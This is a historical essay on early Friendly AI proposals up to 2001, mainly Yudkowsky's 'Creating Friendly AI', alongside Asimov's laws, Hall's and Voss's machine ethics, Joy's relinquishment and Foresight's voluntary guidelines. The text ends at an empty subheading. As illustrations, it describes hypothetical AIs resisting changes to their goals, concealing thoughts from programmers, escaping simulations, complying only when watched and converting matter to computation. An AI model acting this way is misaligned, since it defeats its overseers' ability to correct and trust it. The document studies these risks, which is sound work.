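# Early proposals for Friendly AI and for outside oversight of AGI projects

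## The ideas and organisations behind the first proposals, to 2001

A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, and which stays that way as it grows more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. In 2000 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit. He had in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to reason and act across the range of tasks that humans can. Nobody at the time was close to building one, but a few people, most of them outside universities, were already arguing about how to make one safe and who, if anyone, should supervise its builders.

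### Self-improving machines

Much of the urgency came from an argument that I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that does it better than its makers could build a better designer than they could, and that designer could repeat the step. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), the Singularity Institute's book-length design and policy document, used the name "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky's nearest example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that consisted mostly of heuristics, rules of thumb written as code. Some of the heuristics spliced and mutated other heuristics, including the ones that did the mutating. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. Yudkowsky counted it as a first attempt at a seed AI, though one with no general intelligence.

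Yudkowsky planned for a hard takeoff, in which a seed AI improves itself from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence in "weeks or hours" rather than the months or years of a slow takeoff. He thought this was the most likely case, and that a designer should assume it even if it were unlikely. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He also argued that an AI running a traffic system could affect a few million lives, while a superintelligent one could affect billions. A 0.1% chance of superintelligence should therefore weigh about as much as the certainty of a traffic-system AI, since a thousandth of six billion people is six million. He added that he was not a strict utilitarian about such sums and wanted only the qualitative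 point.

The bridge argument matters because people already disagreed about speed. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, expected an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly while it went on working inside a human economy. In a mailing-list message, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) hoped either to talk him out of this view or to get him to agree that overdesigning for the fast case made sense anyway. Overdesigning an AI may be harder than overdesigning a bridge, though. A stronger bridge needs more steel, but a design that must survive a hard takeoff may need answers to questions that a slower project would never face. Yudkowsky granted that one can make the assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, but he advised against giving up too soon.

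Writers of the time used the term "the Singularity" for the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, after which humans can no longer foresee what happens. Yudkowsky compared the human position to that of a dog trying to anticipate the NASDAQ stock exchange. The writers associated the word with the author Vernor Vinge, who had published the paper "The Coming Technological Singularity" in 1993.

The machines of 2000 gave little support to these ideas. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, described existing robots as "often stupider than insects", able to work only in carefully controlled surroundings. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that in a career of designing software and microprocessors he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Both men extrapolated from computing power per dollar,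 which had been rising exponentially for decades. Joy expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, but this forecast about processors left open whether anyone would know how to program a mind on them.

### Asimov's laws and the case against them

Most people who thought about machine safety thought of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Joy called them the most famous ethical rules for robots. Some people took them seriously as engineering. Roger Clarke, for example, used the stories as a thought experiment to find out whether such rules could reliably control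 semi-autonomous machines in the real world. Yudkowsky complained that almost all existing discussion of the subject was framed in terms of Asimov's laws or of "restraining" and "controlling" AIs, and that every proposal he heard for a mandatory feature was for something unbreakable or impossible to remove.

Yudkowsky's objection to Asimov's laws began with implementation. In November 1999 a poster on the Extropians mailing list, a futurist discussion forum, saw no reason not to build the laws into automatons as primary directives. *Re: Asimov Laws* (Finlayson, 1999) preserves Dan Fabulich's reply, which passed on Yudkowsky's argument that a law takes more than one line of code. The programmer also needs code to stop the AI from modifying that line, and then code to protect the protection. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, but by 2001 Yudkowsky had conceded that it need not, since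 the outer layer of inhibitions can also guard itself. He thought the problem was that programmers who hold one feature in place against the rest of the system have to fear every new ability the system gains, because any of them might undo the feature, and so they end up preferring a stupid AI to a capable one.

He also thought the laws rested on a mistake about minds. They make sense as restraints on something that wants to break free, but humans want that because of how they evolved, and a designed mind need not want it. He saw the task as creating a will that is friendly to begin with. One could accept all this and still want a restraint as a backup, in case the programmers get the will wrong. Yudkowsky answered that once the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost", because no restraint built by humans will hold something far more intelligent than they are. This answer depends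 heavily on the assumption of superintelligence. It is much weaker for an AI of roughly human ability, which a restraint might hold for long enough to be useful.

J. Storrs Hall had rejected special rules a year earlier on similar grounds. He wrote that machines smarter than humans would find any loophole in instructions to treat humans as a special case, or any way to reinterpret them, and could reprogram themselves if they found none. He wanted to give them a conscience, a universal ethics that they would have reason to value for themselves. He explained conscience by comparing morality to language. In his account, human brains have structures that dispose people to learn some moral code, as they learn a grammar, and the codes themselves evolve. Many social situations are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does best by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do. A group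 whose members follow rules against their own apparent interest therefore tends to prosper, and others imitate or join it.

Hall considered leaving machines to evolve consciences in the same way. He expected this to work in the long run, after many societies of AIs had wasted themselves fighting one another, but he did not want to wait. He concluded that humans have a duty to build machines morally better than themselves if they can.

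Peter Voss answered with an essay, "Ethics for Transhumans". He summarised his objections in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, where he accused Hall of confusing description with prescription and of never defining or defending the goal his theory implied, which Voss called "group dynamism". He also objected to Hall's low opinion of self-interest and common sense, and held that a morality could be derived rationally. The charge about description is strong, because Hall's successful codes are those that make societies more numerous, more enviable and militarily stronger, and a code can do all of that while treating outsiders, or humans, abominably. Hall did call some codes good and others bad, but he judged them by the vitality of the society that holds them, and a society of machines could be very vital without any people in it.

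Yudkowsky listed only these two essays as writing on the web specifically about Friendly AI. The list leaves out a little related academic work. Hall's bibliography includes a chapter by James Gips on the ethical robot and a forthcoming journal article by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser on artificial moral agents. Even so, Hall judged that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all".

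### Relinquishment and voluntary guidelines

Neither Hall nor Voss addressed who should control the people building AI. The writers of 2001 had two models for this, both of which grew out of worries about other technologies or about a wider range of technologies that included AI.

Joy's article, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, grew out of a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who persuaded him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. Joy argued first that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can all copy themselves, so that one robot or engineered organism can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. The new technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals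 could cause mass destruction, by accident or on purpose. Companies were also developing them for profit, so nobody was in a position to call a halt.

Joy then considered possible ways to avoid the danger. He argued that leaving Earth would abandon most of humanity, and that the emigrants might take the problem with them. He thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. For example, a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

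Joy cited precedents in arms control. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, and conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He also recalled the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed after the Second World War that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of that plan reached the United Nations in June 1946 but failed. Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. It would cover computer networks as well as physical sites, with new protections for intellectual property so that companies could accept the scrutiny. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even at high personal cost.

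Joy himself stated the weak point in his proposal, which is that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Unlike nuclear technologies, the new ones do not separate into military and commercial uses. His successful examples are all of governments giving up weapons, not of an industry giving up its most promising product. The Singularity Institute replied that there is no "we" united enough to relinquish anything.

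The other model came from the Foresight Institute, which K. Eric Drexler had started in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute was concerned with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things with molecular precision, and above all with the self-replicating devices that might come with it. Drexler and at least eleven others drafted guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The institute released the first public version on 14 June 2000 and announced it in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

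The guidelines mainly addressed researchers and companies in the field. The Foresight Institute wanted them never to build a replicator that could copy itself in a natural environment. Its suggested safeguards included making devices depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, making replication depend on a broadcast signal, and programming in a termination date. The guidelines also called for audit trails in replication systems and for encrypting any blueprint a device carried, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. Developers were to share the means of production only with others who had accepted the guidelines, but this restriction did not cover finished products.

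The guidelines were voluntary. The drafters cited the American government's guidelines on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their protocols for review even though they didn't have to. They also distrusted bans, because a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. As a group, they did not endorse any treaty. They proposed incentives instead of legal compulsion. Insurers could give discounts to organisations that certified their compliance, and organisations that refused to follow the guidelines would, where possible, lose access to intellectual property and markets. Later versions might add laboratory certification, unannounced inspections and stiff penalties, and the drafters expected that the guidelines would eventually have to become specific enough to support enforceable law.

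The difference between Joy's plan and the Foresight Institute's was therefore smaller than that between a ban and self-regulation. Both plans included outside inspection, as a condition of Joy's treaties and as a possible later stage of Foresight's scheme. Joy also took part in a discussion of Foresight's guidelines in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to have insurance. But Foresight presented a later edition of the guidelines, version 4, as a set of self-assessment scorecards.

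### The Singularity Institute and the mailing lists

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Singularity Institute) began in 2000 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. It was a tax-exempt public charity that asked for donations. By its own account of June 2001, it existed "in the belief that Friendly AI is the best technological challenge to confront first", and it was both running a project to build a Friendly AI and trying to win other projects over to the idea.

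Before he had a text on friendliness, Yudkowsky was writing "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for the machine itself. In September 2000 he took what he expected to be a short break from the design to write "a small subpaper" on making the AI friendly. Yudkowsky (2001), in *'Friendly AI' appears at last!*, announced a draft for comment on 18 April 2001. The subpaper had taken eight months and was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the 360 kilobytes of everything else in the parent work.

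He made the announcement on the Extropians list, one of the email lists where nearly all the argument took place. By October 2000 Yudkowsky and Goertzel were also trading comments on Friendly AI on a list called SL4. Part of the later debate took place on the AGI list. The messages are informal and were often written within hours of the ones they answer, so they are better evidence of what people thought when they wrote them than of their settled positions.

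Very few people were involved. Asked in October 2000 who was working on friendly AI, Brian Atkins could name only Yudkowsky, Goertzel (who he hoped would start thinking about it more) and Marvin Minsky, the most senior academic AI researcher of the three. Yudkowsky disagreed about Minsky. By Yudkowsky's account, Minsky worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering with the work. Yudkowsky considered this the beginner's stage of the subject, though it was about as clear a one-sentence statement of the danger as anyone on the lists produced.

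Hall, Voss and Yudkowsky were all senior associates of the Foresight Institute. Drexler, its chairman, helped to draft the nanotechnology guidelines, commented on Hall's essay before publication, and strongly recommended it in the Foresight Institute's notice *'Ethics for Machines' paper*. He and Goertzel then provided the praise that opens *Creating Friendly AI*. These endorsements came from within a circle of friends and correspondents, so they are weak evidence of how the wider research community would have judged the work. Yudkowsky planned to discuss his draft at a Foresight gathering the month he circulated it, and the institute launched version 1.0 on 15 June 2001.

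## The 2001 design for a Friendly AI

Apart from a closing chapter on policy, *Creating Friendly AI* is about how an AI could come to have good goals and keep them. Yudkowsky distinguished problems of content, acquisition and structure. Content meant getting an AI to make a particular moral decision correctly, acquisition meant making it able to learn what Friendliness is, and structure meant making it want to learn. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because learning and correcting moral knowledge is much like learning and correcting any other knowledge. An AI that could not do this, he argued, would not be intelligent enough to need Friendliness. He was also nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, possibly deep philosophical ones, so most of his design consists of ways for the AI to recover from them.

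### Premises about machine minds

Yudkowsky doubted that any human restraint could hold a superintelligent AI. He also ruled out every solution that depends on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because the AI could modify itself. Suppose programmers write code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence. A young AI will believe it, but once the AI can ask why it believes what it believes, it will find the anomaly and correct it. He expected the same to happen to any inhibition that the AI has no reason of its own to keep. This gave him a second reason for saying that once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost".

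He thought that other human drives, like the wish to break free, would be missing from a machine unless somebody put them there. His main example was the response to a punch in the nose. A human's fists clench before any thought. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch served some purpose. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker sees it as an opponent, and that people throw fewer punches at someone who returns them. Humans retaliate by instinct because evolution favoured individuals who did, and an instinct that complicated does not appear in source code by accident. He thought the same of selfishness. In his account, goals that centre on the self are an extra feature that evolution gave humans and that an AI would lack.

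People he argued with often replied that the AI would discover that retaliation is useful and then build the instinct into itself for speed. He answered that this change would work against the AI's own goals, because a computer running at two billion steps a second would gain almost nothing from the added speed and would lose the chance to check each time whether retaliating serves those goals.

This addresses hatred and resentment better than danger. Yudkowsky himself described "convergent subgoals", which almost any goal would give an AI a reason to pursue. Whatever an AI's goals are, it will usually achieve them more fully if something that shares them continues to exist and becomes more capable. Many goals would also benefit, if only slightly, from turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. He replied that a convergent subgoal cannot override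 the goal it serves, so an AI that cares about people will not pursue it at their expense. The reply is sound, but it makes safety depend entirely on whether the top goal is right.

He rejected safety through mutual benefit for a related reason. An AI of roughly human ability would stay on good terms with people whatever its goals, because they could help or hurt it, but this motive would fade as the AI became more powerful. He thought that programming the AI to stay loyal after it stopped benefiting would be no easier than programming unconditional Friendliness. He also thought it would be riskier, because an allied AI might give humanity 1% of the galaxy in return for creating it and keep the rest.

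### One supergoal

A supergoal is something an AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it expects this to serve a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Everything else the AI does, including curiosity and self-improvement, has value only because the AI predicts it will lead to more Friendliness. Yudkowsky called this value desirability, and it passes from predicted effects back to their causes. In one of his examples, an outcome is worth 14.81 units more than its absence, so an event with an 83% chance of causing it is worth 12.29. If the prediction changes, the value changes too. The design doesn't need Friendliness to override harmful plans, because a plan that does not lead to Friendliness has no value.

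Yudkowsky most wanted to prevent programmers from turning a means into an end. Suppose they want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and make finding it the AI's supergoal. The AI converts the solar system into computers to find the proof, killing everyone, including the people who wanted it. For the programmers, the proof was a subgoal, and their reason for wanting it implied limits that they failed to give the AI. Similarly, an AI traffic controller that treats fast traffic as good in itself might run over pedestrians to raise speeds, because no one had told it that this was bad. Yudkowsky's rule was that the AI's reasons should mirror the programmers' reasons. If they want it to spend most of its effort on improving itself, they should tell it that they want this because a more capable Friendly AI will help more people later.

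An AI with the right supergoal can still do something stupid. It may know that heavy objects fall and that falling objects hurt people, and still drop a refrigerator out of a third-storey window because it did not think about the consequences. Thinking hard about every action would take too much computation, so Yudkowsky suggested quick checks to pick out the actions that deserve long thought, such as measuring how many grams of matter an action affects.

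He also needed a substitute for pain and pleasure in animals, because an AI has to stop doing what fails. In his illustration, an AI's goal is to make a loud noise. It has observed a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone, and assigns an 80% probability to the theory that flashes of light cause noise 95% of the time. It can make a flash with its monitor. The noise has a value of 100 units and making a flash has a value of -1, so the AI tries it, but detects no noise. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, cuts the theory's probability from 80% to about 17%. A second failure cuts it to about 1%, and the AI stops because the expected value of another flash is now negative. An AI that simply came to value anything it had observed alongside noise would keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed.

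The same arithmetic can make an AI persistent. If programmers tell it with 98% confidence that curiosity has a very large benefit about once in a thousand tries, that confidence falls to 10% only after 6,086 failures in a row.

### Goals as hypotheses

All of this depends on a supergoal that might itself be wrong. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction to the theory published on KurzweilAI.net in May 2001, illustrates the problem with a car-factory AI whose fixed supergoal is to paint cars green. If the factory decides to switch to red, an AI that can understand and modify itself will resist. It predicts that, with the new goal, it would paint cars red, and it judges that future by its present goal, which favors green cars. It does not need to dislike anyone or care about its own survival. It would also resist any attempt to make its goal revisable, for the same reason. The Singularity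 Institute therefore wanted developers to add the ability to revise goals while an AI is still too weak to stop them.

Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics, in which Friendliness is something outside the AI, and the AI's current supergoals are hypotheses about it that may be incomplete or wrong. Whatever the programmers say about goals is evidence, including the goals they typed in at the start, which show only what the programmers thought the AI's goals should be. *What is Friendly AI?* compares this with learning the colour of the sky. A programmer types that the sky is blue, and the AI gives the claim a probability based on how likely the programmer is to know. When the programmer adds the next day that the sky looks different at night, the AI revises its belief and sees no reason to defend the old one.

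A small calculation shows how a correction would work. The numbers are illustrative, and are not Yudkowsky's. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that people want a certain action, and believes that the programmer is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The programmer says no. Perhaps people do want the action and the programmer is mistaken, which had a probability of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Or perhaps they don't want it and the programmer is right, which had a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of both:

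P(wanted, given "no") = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32

The AI's confidence falls from 90% to about 32%. If a wanted action does as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the AI now expects going ahead to do more harm than good, so it stops. The green-painting AI treats the same "no" only as a sign that somebody may be about to get in the way, not as information about what it should want.

The AI in the calculation treats the programmer's "no" as evidence rather than an order. If it had started out 99% sure, it would still be about 84% sure after the same "no" and would carry on. Even at 32%, it would carry on if it expected the action to do three times as much good if wanted as harm if unwanted. Making goals uncertain therefore gives an AI a reason to listen, but how much it listens depends on how confident it was and how reliable it thinks the programmer is, and both estimates could be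 wrong.

Yudkowsky worked through a similar case about whether curiosity leads to discoveries, using numbers that he admitted were arbitrary. The AI starts with a 10% probability that it does. It expects the programmer to say so with a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 0.01% if it is false. When the programmer makes the claim, the AI's probability rises to 99.9%. He pointed out that this result depends almost entirely on how unlikely the programmer would be to make the claim if it were false.

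The programmers therefore have to be honest. If they call statements 99% certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Deliberate exaggeration or lying would cast doubt on everything else they had told it. The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, because it rests partly on what they say about their own reliability. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but thought it tolerable because the AI can test their reliability against the world. He admitted, though, that if the AI already had reason to think their word worthless, reassurance might never change its mind.

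A programmer's statement also matters only while it gives the AI new information. Yudkowsky expected the AI to confirm for itself much of what it had first taken on trust, until it no longer needed the original assurance. He called the point after which the programmers' statements add no information the "Bayesian Boundary". In the calculation above, an AI past this point would already know everything behind the programmer's answer, so it would expect a "no" equally whether or not people want the action. The two likelihoods would cancel, and the 90% would not change. Further correction would be unnecessary by then if the AI had learned Friendliness well. But an AI that had learned it badly and wrongly believed it was past the boundary would ignore the people who could point out its mistake.

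### The causes of moral judgement

Shaper/anchor semantics was meant to let an AI learn the causes of its programmers' verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. The verdicts alone would give it little guidance in cases the programmers never considered. A summary of the document on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, describes these causes, or "shapers", at several depths. Some are explicit moral beliefs, such as a belief in equality. Others are more intuitive, such as a sense of moral symmetry, and some are close to the most basic layer of thought, such as ideas about cause and effect. With a model of the shapers, an AI could guess how the programmers would answer a new question and revise answers they had got wrong. Anchors are features of the AI's structure that let it look for and absorb philosophical content that the programmers have but cannot state.

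Suppose a programmer teaches the AI that everyone's interests count equally, then answers a question about sharing scarce medicine in a way that favours his own town. An AI that learned only from his verdicts would conclude that his town matters more, but one that modelled the causes of those verdicts would notice that the answer does not fit the principle, and could ask him about it or discount it. Yudkowsky wrote that purity of motive counts under these semantics. A goal that a programmer writes in but is secretly ashamed of conflicts with what the programmers have said about good ways to make decisions.

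Partiality to one's own town is also a very common cause of human moral judgement, so the AI needs a way to decide which causes to adopt and which to treat as contamination. Yudkowsky's answer was causal validity semantics, under which the AI examines how its goals came about and whether that history justifies them. In the sky example, the AI believed the sky was blue only because a programmer said it was, so it should drop the belief if the programmer withdraws the statement.

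Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat even its own source code as evidence of what its programmers thought. If a programmer writes a craving for ice cream into the code, the AI learns only that a programmer thought it should crave ice cream. If the programmer could not persuade the AI by typing that opinion at the console, writing it into the code should not persuade the AI either. The AI could use the same reasoning to find fault with the whole design, including, according to the Alignment Forum's summary, the idea of shapers and anchors and the basic architecture of the goal system. Yudkowsky imagined a later researcher writing a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on an entirely different philosophy. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would be smart enough to redesign itself along the lines of that book.

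He used the same idea against wireheading, in which an AI comes to value an internal indicator of success, such as a counter of goals achieved, more than the goals themselves. An AI that foresees this happening to it judges that future by its present goals. It sees that the counter would be enormous but nobody would have received any help, and it treats the fault that would cause this as an invalid source of goals.

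A goal system that judges itself risks circular reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that some circularity might be impossible to remove, and asked that the system at least survive its own judgement. That is a weak test. The AI that paints cars green passes it, since it judges its goal by that same goal. Unlike the car painter, a Friendly AI keeps treating outside evidence as relevant to what its goals should be, so the quality of that evidence, and of the first rules for interpreting it, matters more than the self-examination.

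### Safeguards with the AI's consent

Yudkowsky rejected imposed restraints but still wanted safeguards, and he argued that a Friendly AI would agree to them. Humans argue about who deserves trust partly because each person reasons from their own position. If John Doe says that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. An AI without a self at the centre of its goals could assess itself as it would any other machine. It would recommend precautions for another AI that was new and untested, so it should recommend them for itself too. He called this agreement between AI and programmers "unity of will".

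He expected some disagreements to remain but shrink as both sides learned more. Until then, the AI would act against the programmers only if it valued the action more than continued cooperation with them. He also thought that a young AI should follow human decisions that looked catastrophic to it, after complaining as much as possible, because it would be wrong more often than the humans. This partly solves the problem of the AI that is 99% sure. That AI has another reason to stop, because it knows that young AIs can be very sure and still be wrong.

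Yudkowsky turned this last thought into a special kind of rule, the ethical injunction. It has no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than correctly. He took the idea from human experience. People who conclude that the end justifies the means in their own case have usually been wrong, so reaching that conclusion is poor evidence that it is true. His main example for an AI was a rule never to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI finds a convincing argument for hiding something, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with the AI.

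The rule against hiding things has to end at some point, because Yudkowsky could imagine a far more intelligent AI having good reasons to hide something from him. But a young AI that decides it is already intelligent enough to set the rule aside has probably malfunctioned. He suggested letting the AI ignore the rule once it had superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error", and thought this was probably safe because an AI would not be tempted to overrate itself. The AI could still overrate itself by mistake. A margin covers small errors, but if the AI's way of measuring its own intelligence is badly wrong, the error could exceed any margin it calculates in the same way.

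He also conceded that an AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about ethical injunctions, and that one that is still Friendly may not need them. Their main use was to let the programmers and a still-Friendly AI cooperate against what the AI might later become. The "poor man's flight recorder", as he called it, served this purpose. While still Friendly, the AI would help set up a continuous, human-readable log of its thoughts in storage it could not alter. If it later decided to hide something, the log would record that intention before the hiding could start.

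The log protects against a scenario that Yudkowsky took seriously, though he expected most failures to come with plenty of warning. He thought programmers would see perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged Friendliness, and several dozen glaring failures of Friendliness before one that nobody noticed. In his nightmare case, an innocent error flattens the goal system of an AI too immature to check its own code, and shows itself only after the AI is clever enough to conceal it. The log would help here only if people could read the AI's thoughts. As a precaution, he advised designers to assume that they couldn't, and that an AI that tried to hide unfriendly thoughts would probably succeed. In that case, the log might contain nothing useful.

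Yudkowsky proposed wisdom tournaments to test whether an AI could cope with problems its designers had not foreseen. He observed that much human wisdom comes from compensating for human faults. He wrote that he had been born with a biased mind and had seen his whole philosophy collapse several times, yet had remained an altruist. An AI that was well designed from the start would have no such record, so he wanted it to simulate itself with added faults, such as unreliable hardware, false information, tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, and even "an instinct to kill and destroy". It would then look for general rules that would have kept the damaged version Friendly. A rule did not count if it relied on more advance knowledge of the right answer than a human had when solving the same problem.

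He saw that this meant creating a hostile AI on purpose, and that a simulated one might escape. "I'm not quite sure how to get around this problem," he wrote. His best idea was to run a "shadowself" inside the AI's own mind, so that the AI could read all of the shadowself's thoughts and stop it if it began planning to escape. The first layer of safeguards should be strong enough never to fail, and a much stronger layer should sit behind it. If the first layer failed even once, that would be a signal to give up tournaments, perhaps for good. He reserved tournaments for mature AIs, so they could not help with a fault that did its damage early.

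### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky did not think every project needed all of this at once. In the Alignment Forum's account, external reference semantics becomes necessary as soon as an AI could resist changes to its goals or form the idea of protecting them. Causal validity semantics becomes necessary once the AI could understand that its philosophy might fall into crisis. By the time a hard takeoff is remotely possible, the AI needs full causal validity semantics and a set of shapers that its programmers understand well, and it must be able to keep discovering what Friendliness is without their help.

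A project could fall behind this schedule if the AI improved faster than its makers expected. For that case Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to hold off on a takeoff until they catch up. He thought an AI could wait because humans take risks to compete with other humans who take them, whereas an AI could put off dangerous actions for hours, weeks or years until its abilities had caught up with the problem. This holds for a project with no close rivals, but a project that feared losing a race would have less reason to ask for the delay.

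The request also depends on the AI already being Friendly enough to grant it. It would therefore be most useful for an AI with decent but unfinished goals, which can see that a short wait reduces the risk of a permanent mistake. An AI like the car painter would have good reason to refuse, or to agree and then go ahead anyway.

### Friendliness and the Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky put off defining Friendliness for as long as the design allowed. He informally summarized it as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant this summary for people, not as an instruction to an AI. His working assumption was "volition-based Friendliness", under which a Friendly AI does not cause pain, death or alteration that the person has not chosen, tries to do something about such things when it sees them, and tries to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. On this view, death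 would be bad only because, and only when, somebody does not want to die. He thought individual volition might turn out to be the whole of Friendliness, but he wasn't sure enough to rule out everything else that goes into human ethics.

According to the Alignment Forum's summary, volitional Friendliness was a starting position, meant to keep the AI's behaviour acceptable while its shapers converged on what Yudkowsky called "normative altruism". Ideally, every well-built Friendly AI would converge on the same answer, so that he could speak of *the* Friendly AI. If perfect convergence proved impossible, he would accept "sufficient" convergence.

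Yudkowsky's hope that people's values would converge drew on the idea that many moral disputes are disputes about facts. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so an AI could settle the matter by finding out which side is safer. He admitted that he had to invent the example because he could think of no interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms. This admission seriously weakens the case for convergence. If people would still disagree after learning all the facts, the AI must either choose between them or find an arrangement under which it does not have to.

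In Yudkowsky's default picture, the first superintelligent AI would act as a "Transition Guide", safely developing dangerous technologies such as nanotechnology and guiding humanity to whatever lies beyond the Singularity. It might then create or become a Sysop, a superintelligence that serves as the operating system for all the matter in human space. In this Sysop Scenario, nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without explicit permission, because the Sysop would not carry out the physical steps. Violating someone's living space would be as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. Within their own space, people could do as they liked.

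Many people objected that no Friendly AI would take so much power, even temporarily. Yudkowsky replied that they were confusing physical power with the way human dictators use it. Humans have good reason to distrust anyone with too much power, because evolution left humans with a tendency to abuse it, but an AI without that tendency would not need the same rule. This reply addresses the fear of abuse, but not the objection that it is wrong for anything to hold such power over people who never agreed to it, however well it behaves. A person who doesn't want a Sysop at all also has a volition, which cannot be fulfilled while everyone else has a Sysop.

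Yudkowsky called the scenario a side issue with no direct part in the design, but valued it as an extreme case that shows how much depends on getting Friendliness right. It also shows how much a rule about consent leaves undecided. He quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* in which a citizen who goes mad can suffer for an immense time because his mind is too damaged to authorise help. He wrote "defined how?" next to Egan's terms "self-aware" and "without consent", and asked whether the citizen could have authorised help in advance. In 2004 he returned to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow, and in what form, in his proposal for Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

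### Gaps in the design

The design covers what an AI should be able to think in much more detail than how to build such an AI. The rule against concealment, for example, requires the AI to model the programmers, their beliefs about it, and how its own actions change those beliefs. Yudkowsky listed these abilities carefully but left the intelligence they require to a companion paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. He also did not show where the AI would get sound estimates of how often its programmers are right. He believed that his scheme for learning from failed actions was mathematically consistent when an AI reflects on it, but said he could not be bothered to prove it, and offered to name in the text anyone who proved or disproved it. Goertzel came to doubt that any goal would survive repeated self-modification.

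*What is Friendly AI?* nevertheless argued that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all. It reasoned that any AI capable of doing serious good or harm must already be able to learn facts and correct its beliefs. Such an AI could learn and correct goals in the same way, provided it started with the idea that its goals are uncertain and came from humans. The argument depends mainly on this condition, which is also where later technology differs most from what Yudkowsky had in mind.

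Yudkowsky warned readers not to interpret the boxes in his diagrams as simple data structures, since a goal might be "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences". But he planned for an AI that understands its own goal system, holds explicit beliefs about it and can change any part of it. He thought a careful designer should not count on the easier case, an AI built from "self-opaque neural nets". That kind of AI could not fully rewrite its goals or resist modification, and its programmers could change it without giving it reasons.

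The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training that adjusts vast numbers of numerical weights. Developers can retrain them without first persuading them, as he supposed. But no line of code states such a network's supergoal, so nobody can make that goal uncertain by rewriting it. Developers can train a network to accept correction, then test it by correcting it and observing its response. A network might pass such a test because it had learned to treat its goals as hypotheses, or because it had learned to comply only when somebody was checking.

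## What the Singularity Institute asked of developers, supporters and governments in 2001

A design for a Friendly AI protects people only if the builders of the first powerful AI use it. Yudkowsky proposed roles for each group in the closing chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* and a few pages before it. The Singularity Institute would build an AI with more safeguards than it yet needed, and companies would build in a smaller set with help from an institute adviser. Supporters would fund the technology or project they preferred. He gave governments no role. He marked his sections on regulation and relinquishment with minus signs, and put a plus sign on "selective support", the policy of speeding up the safer technology instead of restricting the others. The draft he circulated in April 2001 had the same signs, in a policy chapter that took up less than a twentieth of the text.

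### Nonprofit and commercial developers

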